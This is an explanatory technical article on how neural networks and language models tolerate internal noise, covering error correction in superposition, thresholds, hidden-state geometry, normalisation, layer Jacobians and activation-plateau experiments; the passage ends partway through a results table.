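A model that only stores features can tolerate some interference, but when a model computes new features from old ones, errors in the old features carry over into the new ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that takes m on/off features, only a few of which are on at once, and computes whether both features in each pair are on. The obvious design needs one neuron per pair, or about m²/2 neurons.

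A design that needs fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the features that are on, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether both features in a pair are on, the network averages over all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If only one of the pair is on, a few of these neurons may still be active because their subsets include another active feature. If 2 out of 50 neurons output 1, the average is 0.04 instead of 0.

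The next layer's inputs already contain such errors, and it adds its own. Hänni and colleagues note that the error in a simple chain of these layers can grow exponentially. If it doubled at each layer, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, which is more than half the gap between off and on.

Their remedy is to follow each computing layer with a layer that cleans up the features. It reads every feature, copies it to a random set of neurons, and applies a staircase function to each neuron. Between 0 and 1, the staircase is

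round(x) = 3 [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

It rounds any value within a third of a whole number to exactly that number, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. The method fails if interference moves a neuron by more than a third, or if so many active features share a neuron that their sum falls outside the staircase's range, at 2 or −2. With a suitable choice of random sets, these failures are rare enough that each feature's error shrinks. A network of width d can then compute on roughly d^1.5 features per layer, to almost any depth.

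This proves that correction is sufficient in a particular design, but not that every network computing in superposition needs correction layers. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a design that removes interference as part of the computation and produces exact answers, so its layers can follow one another without separate correction. The paper also proves that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, far fewer than the number they can represent, which is exponential in n.

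Both papers analyse on/off features in plain ReLU networks. Hänni and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a large fraction of features in real networks are sparse. In a transformer, an MLP neuron can filter out interference when it computes a new feature, but the interference stays in the residual stream unless a block adds an equal and opposite vector.

### What a threshold does to noise

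The staircase works because it is flat near zero, and a simple threshold has the same advantage. Suppose a later unit sums the readings of 1,001 features to detect whether any of them is active. One feature is on, with a reading of 1. The other 1,000 are off, but each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The variances of independent errors add, so the noise in the direct sum has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 0.1, or about 3.2, which is roughly three times the signal of 1. If the unit classified a feature as on whenever the sum exceeded 0.5, it would be right only about 56 per cent of the time.

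If each reading has to exceed 0.5 before it is added to the sum, an inactive feature gets through only when its noise exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The true signal almost always passes, and the chance that even one of the 1,000 inactive features does is about 1 in 3,500.

The threshold also discards weak signals. A feature with a true strength of 0.3 passes only 2 per cent of the time. Closer to the threshold, a feature of strength 0.45 passes 31 per cent of the time and one of strength 0.55 passes 69 per cent. A slight disturbance here can switch a feature fully on or off, so the threshold amplifies noise in this range instead of suppressing it.

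The protection also weakens quickly as noise increases. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.2 lets through about 6 of the 1,000 inactive features, and tripling it to 0.3 lets through about 48.

Random feature directions in GPT-2 small would produce too much interference for thresholds to remove. With 100 active features of equal strength in 768 coordinates, the interference would have a standard deviation of 0.36 times the signal, and about 1,650 of the 19,900 inactive features would exceed a threshold of half the signal. If GPT-2 relies on thresholds, its features must interfere less than random ones would, its thresholds must be higher, or fewer features must be active at once.

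Smooth activation functions only approximate a threshold. At an input of zero, SiLU passes on half of any small change. At −5, it shrinks a small change by a factor of about 38, whereas ReLU removes the change completely. A SwiGLU neuron therefore suppresses noise well only if its gate input is strongly negative.

Heimersheim uses the same reasoning to explain why random pushes might do little damage in a real model. In 768 coordinates, a random push changes a typical feature's reading by 1/28 of the push's length. The largest change among 20,000 features is about four times that, or about 1/7 of the length. If inactive features start at zero, a random push must therefore be about seven times as long as a push aimed at a single feature before any inactive feature crosses its threshold.

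He adds that the evidence does not fit this account neatly. When he fed random directions into a sparse autoencoder, they activated anywhere from 10 to 20,000 features, though he was unsure whether this was a proper use of the autoencoder. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later tested the theory more directly.

### Tests of sparse networks under noise

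*How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) explains the advantage of sparsity by counting matches between patterns. For example, if a stored pattern has 24 ones among 1,000 entries, another pattern could count as a match when it shares at least 12 of those ones. A noisy copy can then lose half of its ones and still match. A random pattern with 24 ones has less than a one in a trillion chance of matching, while a random dense pattern with 500 ones matches more than half the time.

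When entries can take values other than 0 and 1, this advantage depends on their scale. If the entries of the incoming vector are much larger than expected, even a few shared entries can trigger a false match. Hidden states can contain such large entries, in the form of outlier coordinates and massive activations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to them.

Ahmad and Scheinkman built small convolutional networks that kept only the most active units in each layer and had sparse connections in the final hidden layer. They tested the networks on handwritten digits with 0 to 50 per cent of the pixels turned nearly white. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on an image transformer trained on ImageNet. Their sparse version kept only the 128 most active neurons in each MLP layer, and they added three kinds of noise to the test images at five levels of severity.

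| Accuracy | Standard network | Sparser network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no noise | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Digits, average over 11 noise levels | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, no noise | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 39.5% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet, impulse noise | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet, shot noise | 38.6% | 40.7% |

Sparsity helped in both tests, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparse network also correctly recognised 29 per cent more spoken words in white noise than the standard network.

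The digit result is hard to attribute to sparse activations alone, because the networks also differed in size and in some details of training. Sparse connections had mixed effects. With dense activations in the final hidden layer, average accuracy was 93.0 per cent with dense connections but 64.2 per cent with sparse ones. The ImageNet comparison is better controlled, but its standard network was probably sparse already. Li and colleagues found that about 6 per cent of neurons were active in a similar image transformer, or around 190 of 3,072, so limiting the number to 128 is a modest change. That may be why the gain was only two to three points.

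Newer work studies mixtures of experts, in which a router chooses which experts run. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) analyses a linear model whose input has several blocks. Only one block carries a signal at a time, but noise affects them all. A dense model processes every block and so takes in all the noise, while a mixture with the same total number of parameters processes only the block with the signal.

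The dense model can reduce the error from noise only by shrinking its weights. With ten equally likely blocks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that the best dense model uses 50 per cent of each true weight and the best expert uses 91 per cent.

This assumes that the router always picks the right expert, but noise could also make it pick the wrong one. Still, Sun and colleagues also found in experiments that routed classifiers trained on a language model's activations were more robust to noise than a single linear classifier. On synthetic data, two-layer mixtures with ReLU were also more robust to noise than dense networks.

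If sparsity and robustness go together, training for robustness might also make a model's features sparser. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard transformer with one trained on adversarial inputs (inputs designed to cause errors). With the same dictionary size and sparsity, a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's residual stream with 2.65 per cent less error than the standard model's. The difference was consistent across three autoencoders per model, but it is small, and retraining the autoencoder doesn't show how much two separately trained transformers would differ by chance.

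There is fair evidence that sparse activations make networks more robust to noisy inputs. This evidence is less informative about isotropic noise inside a language model, because the earlier layers change the form of noise in an image or recording.

### Thresholds and unused directions

Unlike a threshold, a low-dimensional subspace protects a model by admitting only a fixed share of isotropic noise, so doubling the noise doubles the disturbance that later layers receive. This protection holds at every noise level, but it doesn't help against noise in the directions that those layers read.

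A threshold can block noise even in directions that later layers read, as long as each feature's reading stays below the threshold. Because thresholding is nonlinear and applies to each feature separately, weak noise may have almost no effect while noise three times as strong activates dozens of features.

Superposition also makes unused directions unlikely. If later layers read 20,000 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, those directions probably span the space, so noise in any direction changes some of the readings. Such a model could resist noise well even if its hidden states were isotropic. A model whose hidden states occupy few directions could still be fragile if it had no thresholds and the noise fell in those directions.

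Gradually increasing the noise can distinguish the two kinds of protection. With unused directions alone, the disturbance should grow in proportion to the noise from the start. With a threshold, the disturbance should instead stay flat at first and then rise steeply, a pattern researchers call an activation plateau.

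## What random noise does to a concentrated vector

If later layers read only a small fraction of the directions in a hidden state, most random noise falls outside those directions. This part of the argument that concentration protects against noise follows from symmetry alone. Whether it helps a transformer depends on what determines the size of the noise and on whether hidden states are large in the directions that later layers read.

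### How much noise lands in k directions

If a random perturbation of length 1 in d dimensions is equally likely to point in any direction, all its entries have the same distribution. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the sum of any k of them averages k/d. The same holds for its components along any k mutually perpendicular directions, because rotating the axes onto those directions doesn't change the distribution of the noise.

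If the output depends on 40 of 4,096 directions, then on average 40/4,096, or about 1 per cent, of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those directions. The square root of 1 per cent is 10 per cent, so the part that affects the output is about a tenth as long as the whole perturbation. The logits therefore change about a tenth as much as they would if the whole perturbation lay in those 40 directions, and the KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small perturbation, is about a hundredth as large.

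The share of the noise's squared length that falls in the relevant directions varies from draw to draw. When k is 40, its standard deviation is about a fifth of its average, and in nearly all draws the share is between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The share in a single direction varies much more relative to its average.

The √d factor for linear classifiers comes from the same calculation with k = 1. Only the component at right angles to the decision boundary moves a point towards it, and in a random perturbation that component is typically 1/√d of the length. *Robustness of classifiers* extends the result to noise that is partly random and partly adversarial, where an adversary picks the most damaging perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. Projecting the sensitive direction onto this subspace keeps about m/d of its squared length, so the adversary needs a perturbation √(d/m) times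 as long as the worst case in the full space, which is only 10 times as long when the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions.

The paper tested this prediction on four image classifiers, with subspaces ranging from the whole input space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. The average length needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. For curved boundaries, the proof requires the radius of curvature to be at least about 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. That is 500 times the distance for the smallest subspaces in the test, but over 20,000 times for a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to sparse noise, rounding noise and correlated Gaussian noise.

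These results compare random noise with the worst case, so they don't show that random noise is harmless. If the worst-case perturbation is tiny, 64 times its length may still be small. A language model also has a boundary for every competing token. If 128,000 boundaries were equally close and lay in unrelated directions, a random perturbation would typically cross one at about 15 times the worst-case length, instead of 64 times.

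### Fixed length or fixed size per coordinate

The k/d rule assumes that the length of the noise is fixed. Experimenters often fix it, for example by adding noise 5 per cent as long as the hidden state. But a source of noise may instead disturb each number in the hidden state by a typical amount s, however many numbers there are. The k relevant directions then receive a total variance of ks², which does not depend on d.

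The table gives the typical length of the noise in 40 relevant directions under each assumption. The two agree at a width of 4,096.

| Width of the space | Noise of 0.1 per coordinate | Noise of total length 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 6.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

In the middle column, each extra direction adds noise of its own but leaves the noise in the original 40 directions unchanged. In this case, a wide model with many unused directions is no more robust to noise than a narrow one with none.

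Concentration can still help against noise of fixed size per coordinate, because it makes the entries that later layers use larger relative to the noise. Suppose a hidden state has a squared length of 4,096 and the noise is 0.1 per coordinate. If the hidden state is spread evenly over all its coordinates, its entries are about 1, or 10 times the noise. If it is concentrated in the 40 coordinates that later layers use, those entries are about 10, or 100 times the noise. The empty coordinates don't contribute to this improvement.

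### Covariance and sensitivity

Concentration helps in that example only because the large coordinates are also the ones that later layers use. Two matrices describe these properties separately. The covariance matrix S measures how hidden states vary across tokens, and the sensitivity matrix K measures how the output changes when we disturb one hidden state.

Mudarisov and colleagues define K as JᵀFJ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every entry of the hidden state, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ converts changes in the logits into changes in the output probabilities p. For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence from the original output is approximately

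½ δᵀKδ

If δ is isotropic noise with variance s² per coordinate, the average of δ_iδ_j is s² when i = j and zero otherwise. Only the diagonal of K survives the averaging, so the expected divergence is about

½ s² tr(K)

where the trace, tr(K), is the sum of the diagonal entries and also the total sensitivity over all directions. S does not appear. For a given K and a given size of noise, the damage is the same whether hidden states vary along one direction or along all of them.

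Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, proved a similar formula for the training loss. When noise enters at several layers, each layer contributes half its noise variance times its own trace, plus a remainder that depends on higher derivatives. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the trace terms exceeded the remainder at initialisation for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and also during the first 100 training steps.

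A small perturbation can make the correct next token either more or less likely, so the loss on that token has a first-order term. The KL divergence has no such term because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated the change in loss for individual perturbations. It cancels on average when positive and negative noise are equally likely, so it does not appear in the formula of Camuto and colleagues.

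Two coordinates are enough to separate variance from sensitivity. Let coordinate 1 have a standard deviation of 100 and a readout weight of 0.001, and let coordinate 2 have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. The output is the gap between the logits of two possible tokens:

gap = 0.001 x₁ + x₂

Coordinate 1 holds 99.99 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is almost exactly 1. By these measures the states use only one direction, but the output is far more sensitive to noise in the other. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate shifts the gap by about 0.0005 through coordinate 1 and by about 0.5 through coordinate 2. If the model was split 50–50 between the two tokens, the expected KL divergence is about 0.03, almost all of it from the low-variance coordinate.

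Venkatesh and Kurapath use the covariance of the hidden states to estimate the size of the Jacobian's null space, the set of perturbations v for which Jv = 0. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the covariance cannot safely replace the Jacobian in general. They analyse a tool from Anthropic that averages Jacobians over many texts to find directions with a consistent effect on the output. A direction selected this way can hold arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The proof is a two-dimensional counterexample, so it does not show what is typical. They note that, in the original experiments with the tool, the directions it identified never held more than 10 per cent of the variance.

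### When the signal lines up with the readout

The covariance matters again once we compare the noise with the signal. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, define the noise sensitivity of a layer as the squared error in its output divided by the squared length of the output. For a matrix M with input x, and Gaussian noise whose standard deviation in each coordinate equals the length of x, they prove that this is exactly

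‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Their noise is enormous, about √d times as long as the signal. For noise whose total length is a fraction ε of the signal's, we multiply the expression by ε²/d.

Suppose M keeps 40 of 4,096 coordinates and sets the rest to zero, so that ‖M‖_F² = 40, and the noise is 10 per cent as long as the input. The error in the output then depends on where the signal lies:

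| Share of the signal's squared length in the 40 coordinates | Error relative to output |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 1% (signal spread evenly) | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The same amount of noise passes through M in every row. In the second row, M discards 99 per cent of the squared length of both the noise and the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. The protective argument applies only to the first row.

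We can write the same comparison for a whole set of hidden states with mean zero. If K is roughly constant across them and the noise is scaled to their typical length, the ratio of noise to signal in the output, in squared terms, is

ε² tr(S) tr(K) / (d tr(KS))

This equals ε² if either matrix is isotropic. It is smaller if hidden states vary most in the directions the output is sensitive to, and larger if they vary most in the other directions. In the two-coordinate example, noise of 5 per cent of the typical length is about 3.5 per coordinate, which is 3.5 times the output's ordinary variation. If we swap the two readout weights, the noise is only 3.5 per cent of the output's ordinary variation.

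Arora and colleagues found that training produces the favourable alignment in image classifiers. They added Gaussian noise to a layer's input in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. The noise was 10 per cent as long as the input, and the relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above. Training made individual layers much less sensitive to noise relative to their signal, especially from layer 8 onwards. A second type of network was less protected from noise when they trained it on randomly shuffled labels, so the alignment seems to depend on learning real structure in the data. The result supports the idea behind the third premise, but VGG-19 lacks the residual stream that carries noise past the layers in a transformer.

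### One outlier coordinate can drown the rest

A hidden state with one coordinate at 1,000 and the other 4,095 at about 1 in absolute value has a length of about 1,002, and the outlier holds 99.6 per cent of the squared length. Random noise with 5 per cent of that length is typically about 0.78 in each coordinate. It barely changes the outlier, but it is nearly as large as the values in the other coordinates.

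If all 4,096 coordinates were about 1, the length would be 64, and noise of 5 per cent would be only 0.05 per coordinate. The outlier makes the noise in the ordinary coordinates about 16 times larger. Cosine similarity over the whole vector doesn't show this damage, because it is still 0.999 between the noisy state and the original. Over the ordinary coordinates alone, it is only about 0.79.

Most of the information in this state must be outside the outlier coordinates, because the massive activations in Llama 2 7B are close to constant and replacing them with their averages hardly affected the model. The state would be extremely safe, as the protective argument predicts, if later layers used only the outlier, because the state is nearly one-dimensional and more than 99.9 per cent of the noise falls outside its main direction.

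A narrow cone has the same effect without any outlier coordinate. If hidden states have length 1 and a mean cosine of 0.99, the part that varies between tokens has a typical length of only 0.1. Noise of 5 per cent of the total length is half as long as that part. How much this matters again depends on alignment, because if the variation lies in a few directions, only a small part of the noise falls along them.

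The problem arises only when the noise grows with the length of the whole state. If the noise in each entry is proportional to that entry's size, as with dropout, the outlier receives noise of 50 and the ordinary entries receive 0.05. Camuto and colleagues study this case by giving each entry noise with variance proportional to the square of that entry. The damage then depends on how sensitive the output is to the largest entries.

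### Noise through normalisation

RMSNorm divides the state with the outlier by its root mean square, about 15.7. The outlier becomes 64, the ordinary entries become 0.064, and the noise of 0.78 becomes 0.05. In each ordinary coordinate, the noise is still 78 per cent as large as the signal. The learned factors don't change this ratio, because each one multiplies the signal and the noise in its coordinate equally.

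Normalisation removes noise that points exactly along the hidden state, but that is only one of 4,096 dimensions. Normalisation also limits the size of the disturbance. If the noise is three times as long as the hidden state and roughly at right angles to it, the normalised vector still has length 64, but the signal shrinks to about 32 per cent of its usual size.

The effect of noise depends heavily on whether it enters before or after normalisation. Noise of 0.05 per coordinate is small compared with ordinary entries of 1 in the residual stream, but after normalisation those entries are only 0.064, so the same noise is nearly as large as they are. A normalised vector always has length √d before the learned factors are applied, so noise of a fixed size added at that point is always the same fraction of the vector's length. The table compares the four cases, leaving out the learned factors.

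| Kind of noise | Relative to an ordinary entry, no outlier | With an outlier of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the state's total length | 5% | 78% |
| 5% of each entry | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 per coordinate, before normalisation | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 per coordinate, after normalisation | 5% | 78% |

Learned factors can bring the signal back to 1 in the last case if they multiply the ordinary coordinates by about 16 before the noise is added. They can't help in the first case because the noise is already mixed in.

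The shared divisor also spreads an error from one coordinate to all the others. If the outlier rises from 1,000 to 1,050, the divisor rises by 5 per cent and all 4,095 ordinary entries shrink by almost 5 per cent. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) analyse this kind of interference in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. Suppose one part of a hidden state encodes a token's position and another encodes its type. After normalisation, an attention head that reads only the position still receives a value that depends on the length of the type vector, unless every part has constant length and lies at right angles to the others.

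They then simulated the interference in small transformers trained to add numbers, by randomly changing the lengths of the query, key and value vectors. Changes of up to about 10 per cent made attention switch from one token to another in about 1 per cent of cases. Isotropic noise changes the divisor far less. Noise of 5 per cent of a state's length changes that length by only about 0.1 per cent, because nearly all the noise is at right angles to the state. The interference matters mainly when errors fall on the largest coordinates.

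### Growth and decay over layers

We can follow noise through the network using each layer's Jacobian, which gives the change in the layer's output for a small change in its input. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, its Jacobian is I + R, where the identity matrix I passes the noise on unchanged and R is the response of the attention and MLP blocks. Noise from an early layer is multiplied by the Jacobian of each later layer on its way to the end of the network.

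For noise in a random direction, the average growth in squared length is ‖J‖_F²/d, where J now stands for the layer's Jacobian. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes this average for the MLP and normalisation steps of a trained language model. With J = I + R, it equals

1 + 2 tr(R)/d + ‖R‖_F²/d

The last term is never negative, so a layer can shrink random noise only if tr(R) is sufficiently negative, meaning that its blocks tend to write the opposite of the disturbance they receive. If the response is unrelated to the disturbance, the noise grows.

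Noise can grow with depth and still shrink relative to the hidden state, because the state grows too. If noise grows by 5 per cent per layer and the state by 10 per cent, then after 32 layers the noise is nearly five times its original size and the state is 21 times its original length. The relative error is then less than a quarter of its starting value.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, so most of the corresponding directions shrink under repeated application of the layer. However, a matrix can lengthen a vector even when all its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal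 to 0.9, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (5, 0.9), which is about five times as long. Matrices that behave this way are non-normal, and all three models have strongly non-normal early layers. Random noise can therefore grow for several layers even if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1.

When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers, the product had an effective rank of about 7. A disturbance at the first layer can therefore reach the final hidden state mainly through about 7 of 4,096 directions. The effective rank was about 6 for Gemma and 42 for OLMo. It was about 326 for an untrained OLMo model, so training creates most of the bottleneck.

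Effective rank describes the shape of the response but not its size, so this result supports the protective argument less strongly than it seems to. Seven directions contain 0.17 per cent of the squared length of random noise, or about 4 per cent of its length. If the layers together amplify the noise in those directions 24-fold, it becomes as long as the original noise. Ostrow and colleagues express such growth as a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the logarithm of the amplification divided by the number of layers. A factor of 24 over 32 layers gives an exponent of 0.1, or growth of about 10 per cent per layer. In the experiments by Fernando and Guitchounts, the non-normal structure that produced the bottleneck also increased the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude.

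Their method has two limits. They ran each layer on a single token with no context, so the Jacobians don't capture how noise spreads between tokens through attention. They also computed the eigenvalues from Jacobians averaged over the samples, and Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians.

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) develop a more abstract theory that tracks the agreement between two versions of an input instead of the error. They give a layer a random input and a noisy copy, with correlation ρ between the two, and average the product of the outputs. In an idealised attention layer, this average is proportional to ρ. In their approximation for a stack of ReLU layers, it settles at about 0.21.

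The second result reflects a loss of length more than a loss of agreement between the two versions. ReLU removes half of the expected squared length, so even two identical inputs score only 0.5. If we restore the length after each layer, as normalisation would, the formula implies that inputs with a correlation of 0.90 produce outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.91, so the two versions become slightly more alike. Because the theory leaves out normalisation and residual connections, it doesn't reliably predict whether noise grows in a real transformer.

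### Where the small-noise formula fails

The trace formula and the Jacobians describe noise small enough that the network responds to it linearly. Whether noise is small enough depends on the scale of the features that later layers use, so comparing it with the length of the whole state can be misleading. In the outlier example, noise equal to 5 per cent of the state's length is 78 per cent of the size of each ordinary entry.

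The formula can underestimate the KL divergence when the model is confident. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, a logit gap of about 4.6. A small shift in the gap hardly changes these probabilities, so K is small. If noise shifts the gap by 4.6 in either direction with equal chance, the formula predicts an average KL divergence of 0.10. The true average is 0.34, because half the time the noise makes the two tokens equally likely.

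Attention can also change abruptly. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small noise leaves the weights almost unchanged, but larger noise may raise another token's score above that one's, and the head then copies information from the wrong token. Derivatives at the original state can't be used to tell how close the head is to such a switch. Haris and colleagues account for this possibility in their analysis of attention with random weights, where the result depends on the probability that the noisy copy still selects the same token. Menary and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in their addition models.

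A ReLU network responds exactly linearly to noise until the noise pushes some neuron's input across zero. Arora and colleagues measured the departure from linearity in VGG-19 and found it small for the kind of noise they studied. They argue that well-spread noise switches only a small fraction of the neurons on or off. The departure would be large if the network had thresholds that suppress weak noise and pass strong noise, as in the models of error correction.

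Mudarisov and colleagues compared the quadratic formula with the KL divergence measured in language models for perturbations of several sizes. The formula predicted the divergence well at moderate sizes, where the effect was large enough to measure. A simpler check, which needs no Jacobian, is to double the noise. The KL divergence should quadruple if the formula holds. A much larger increase suggests the noise has begun to cross thresholds or switch attention, and a much smaller one suggests the output is already close to saturation.

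## How much internal noise language models tolerate

Most measurements of tolerance for internal noise follow one design. A researcher runs a prompt, changes the hidden state of one token at an early layer by a known amount, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the result with an undisturbed run. Repeating this with larger changes gives a curve of effect against size of change. The curve should rise steadily from the start if unused directions are the only protection, but stay flat at first if thresholds block weak noise.

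Stefan Heimersheim ran this experiment on GPT-2 small in 2024. He used ten-token passages of web text and changed the last token's state after the first of 12 layers. He then measured how far the change moved the late-layer hidden states, and the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the change.

### Adding noise or rotating the vector

Adding noise changes a hidden state's length as well as its direction. Noise that is perpendicular to the state and has the same length turns the state by 45 degrees and makes it 41 per cent longer. The extra length reduces the relative weight of what later layers add. To separate the two effects, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the state towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed.

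The length of the noise relative to the hidden state can be converted to an angle. Noise at right angles to the state and r times as long turns it by arctan r, so noise a fifth as long turns it by 11 degrees, and noise five times as long turns it by 79 degrees.

Heimersheim also found that perturbations of a given length had much less effect in isotropic directions than in directions drawn to match the mean and covariance of real hidden states, so he used the matched directions for his main tests. The weaker effect of evenly spread noise supports the protective argument.

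### Flat regions around real hidden states

When Heimersheim rotated real hidden states towards random points, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees, which corresponds to adding noise 0.84 times as long as the state. When he started instead from random points with the same mean and covariance as real states, the KL divergence rose immediately, with no activation plateau.

He also pushed real states towards other real states, and the output changed earlier than it did for random directions. He later wrote that he had become less confident in this result, because follow-up work had found baseline effects that might explain much of the difference.

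*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 pushes toward real hidden states and 1,000 toward random ones. The hidden states were about 56 units long, and the targets lay about 40 units away on average. The final hidden state changed fastest after 20.6 units on the way to a real state and after 26.2 units on the way to a random one. The 20.6 units is about halfway to the target, as we would expect if the pushed state were leaving one flat region and entering another.

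They then built synthetic states from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simpler version replaced each active feature of a real state with another that was active about equally often. The more careful version also reproduced how similar each feature's direction was to that of the strongest feature. States from the more careful version behaved much like real ones when used as targets, with the fastest change after 21.7 units. Both kinds of synthetic state had weaker plateaus than real states when used as starting points.

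This is a problem for the simplest threshold explanation. If each feature had its own threshold, any state built from a few features should be well protected. Either the model's thresholds act on features other than the autoencoder's, or the protection depends on which features occur together.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last-token states A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + t(B − A), and increased t from 0 to 1 in small steps. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the final hidden state typically changed little near A and B but sharply around the midpoint.

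The jump was sharper in larger models. In untrained models the curve was close to a straight line. The jump sharpened as training progressed, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Models therefore learn plateaus during training.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions and suggest that they correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, they found a sharp jump between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word. These two prompts call for different continuations. The change between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was steady. However, they divided each curve by the total change between its ends, so a straight line shows that the change had a constant rate but not how large it was. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

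The results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. However, a later Gemma model tolerates internal noise about as well as the other models in the experiments described below, so sharp plateaus may not be necessary for tolerance.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) followed low-dimensional curves of hidden states through a model's layers. It found that real states, unlike synthetic states with a similar distribution, lie in separate attracting basins, regions where the layers draw nearby states together. Attraction is a stronger property than flatness, because the layers shrink the disturbance, while flatness means only that the output does not change.

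### Simpler explanations for plateaus

Some of the flatness would appear in any smooth model, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance and so its curve starts flat. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance between final hidden states also shows the plateau and has no such built-in flatness. In the curves of Giglemiani and colleagues, that distance rises slowly and roughly linearly within the plateau before it jumps, so even a weak disturbance changes the final hidden state slightly.

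Saturation of the output softmax can't produce the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found, because they measured the final hidden state, before the unembedding matrix and the softmax. It could explain plateaus in the output probabilities, since these can stay almost constant when a confident model's logits change by a sizeable amount.

In GPT-2 Large, holding the MLP outputs fixed while the hidden state moves from A to B removes the plateaus completely. The MLPs respond most strongly to small changes near the boundary between two plateaus. Holding the output of every attention block fixed instead hardly alters the curve, even though attention also contains a softmax, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to small changes in its scores.

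Plateaus are also more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note. This fits a check by Janiak and colleagues on Qwen2-1.5B, in which changing the state after layer 7 gave a smoother curve than changing it after layer 1, though the layer 7 curve still had a clear jump.

Normalisation contributes only a little to the shape of these curves. On a straight line between two vectors of equal length at right angles, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, because the vector is shorter there. This bends the curve only gently, and rotating one vector into the other at constant length removes the effect. Untrained models have the same normalisation layers but nearly straight curves. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation also has almost the same plateaus as the original.

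Many neurons contribute to a plateau boundary, so it isn't the threshold of a single neuron. Between two unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues typically found one jump in the output, but hundreds or thousands of gate values in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign.

Heimersheim himself raises the possibility that the comparison with random points shows only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on states unlike any that occurred in training. This alternative is the hardest to exclude. Plateaus around real states fit the error-correction theory, but training could also make a model stable around familiar states for other reasons.

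### Dose and response in larger models

A flat hidden state matters only if the model can still do its task. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* measured this for Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic problems. Its rotation test covered about 65,000 transplants that had produced a correct answer, and replaced each transplanted state h with

‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the direction of h, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α is the cosine similarity between the original and rotated states. The third column of the table converts each rotation into the length of added noise that would turn the state equally far.

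| Cosine similarity α | Rotation | Equivalent added noise, relative to the state | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 0.88 | 82.5% |
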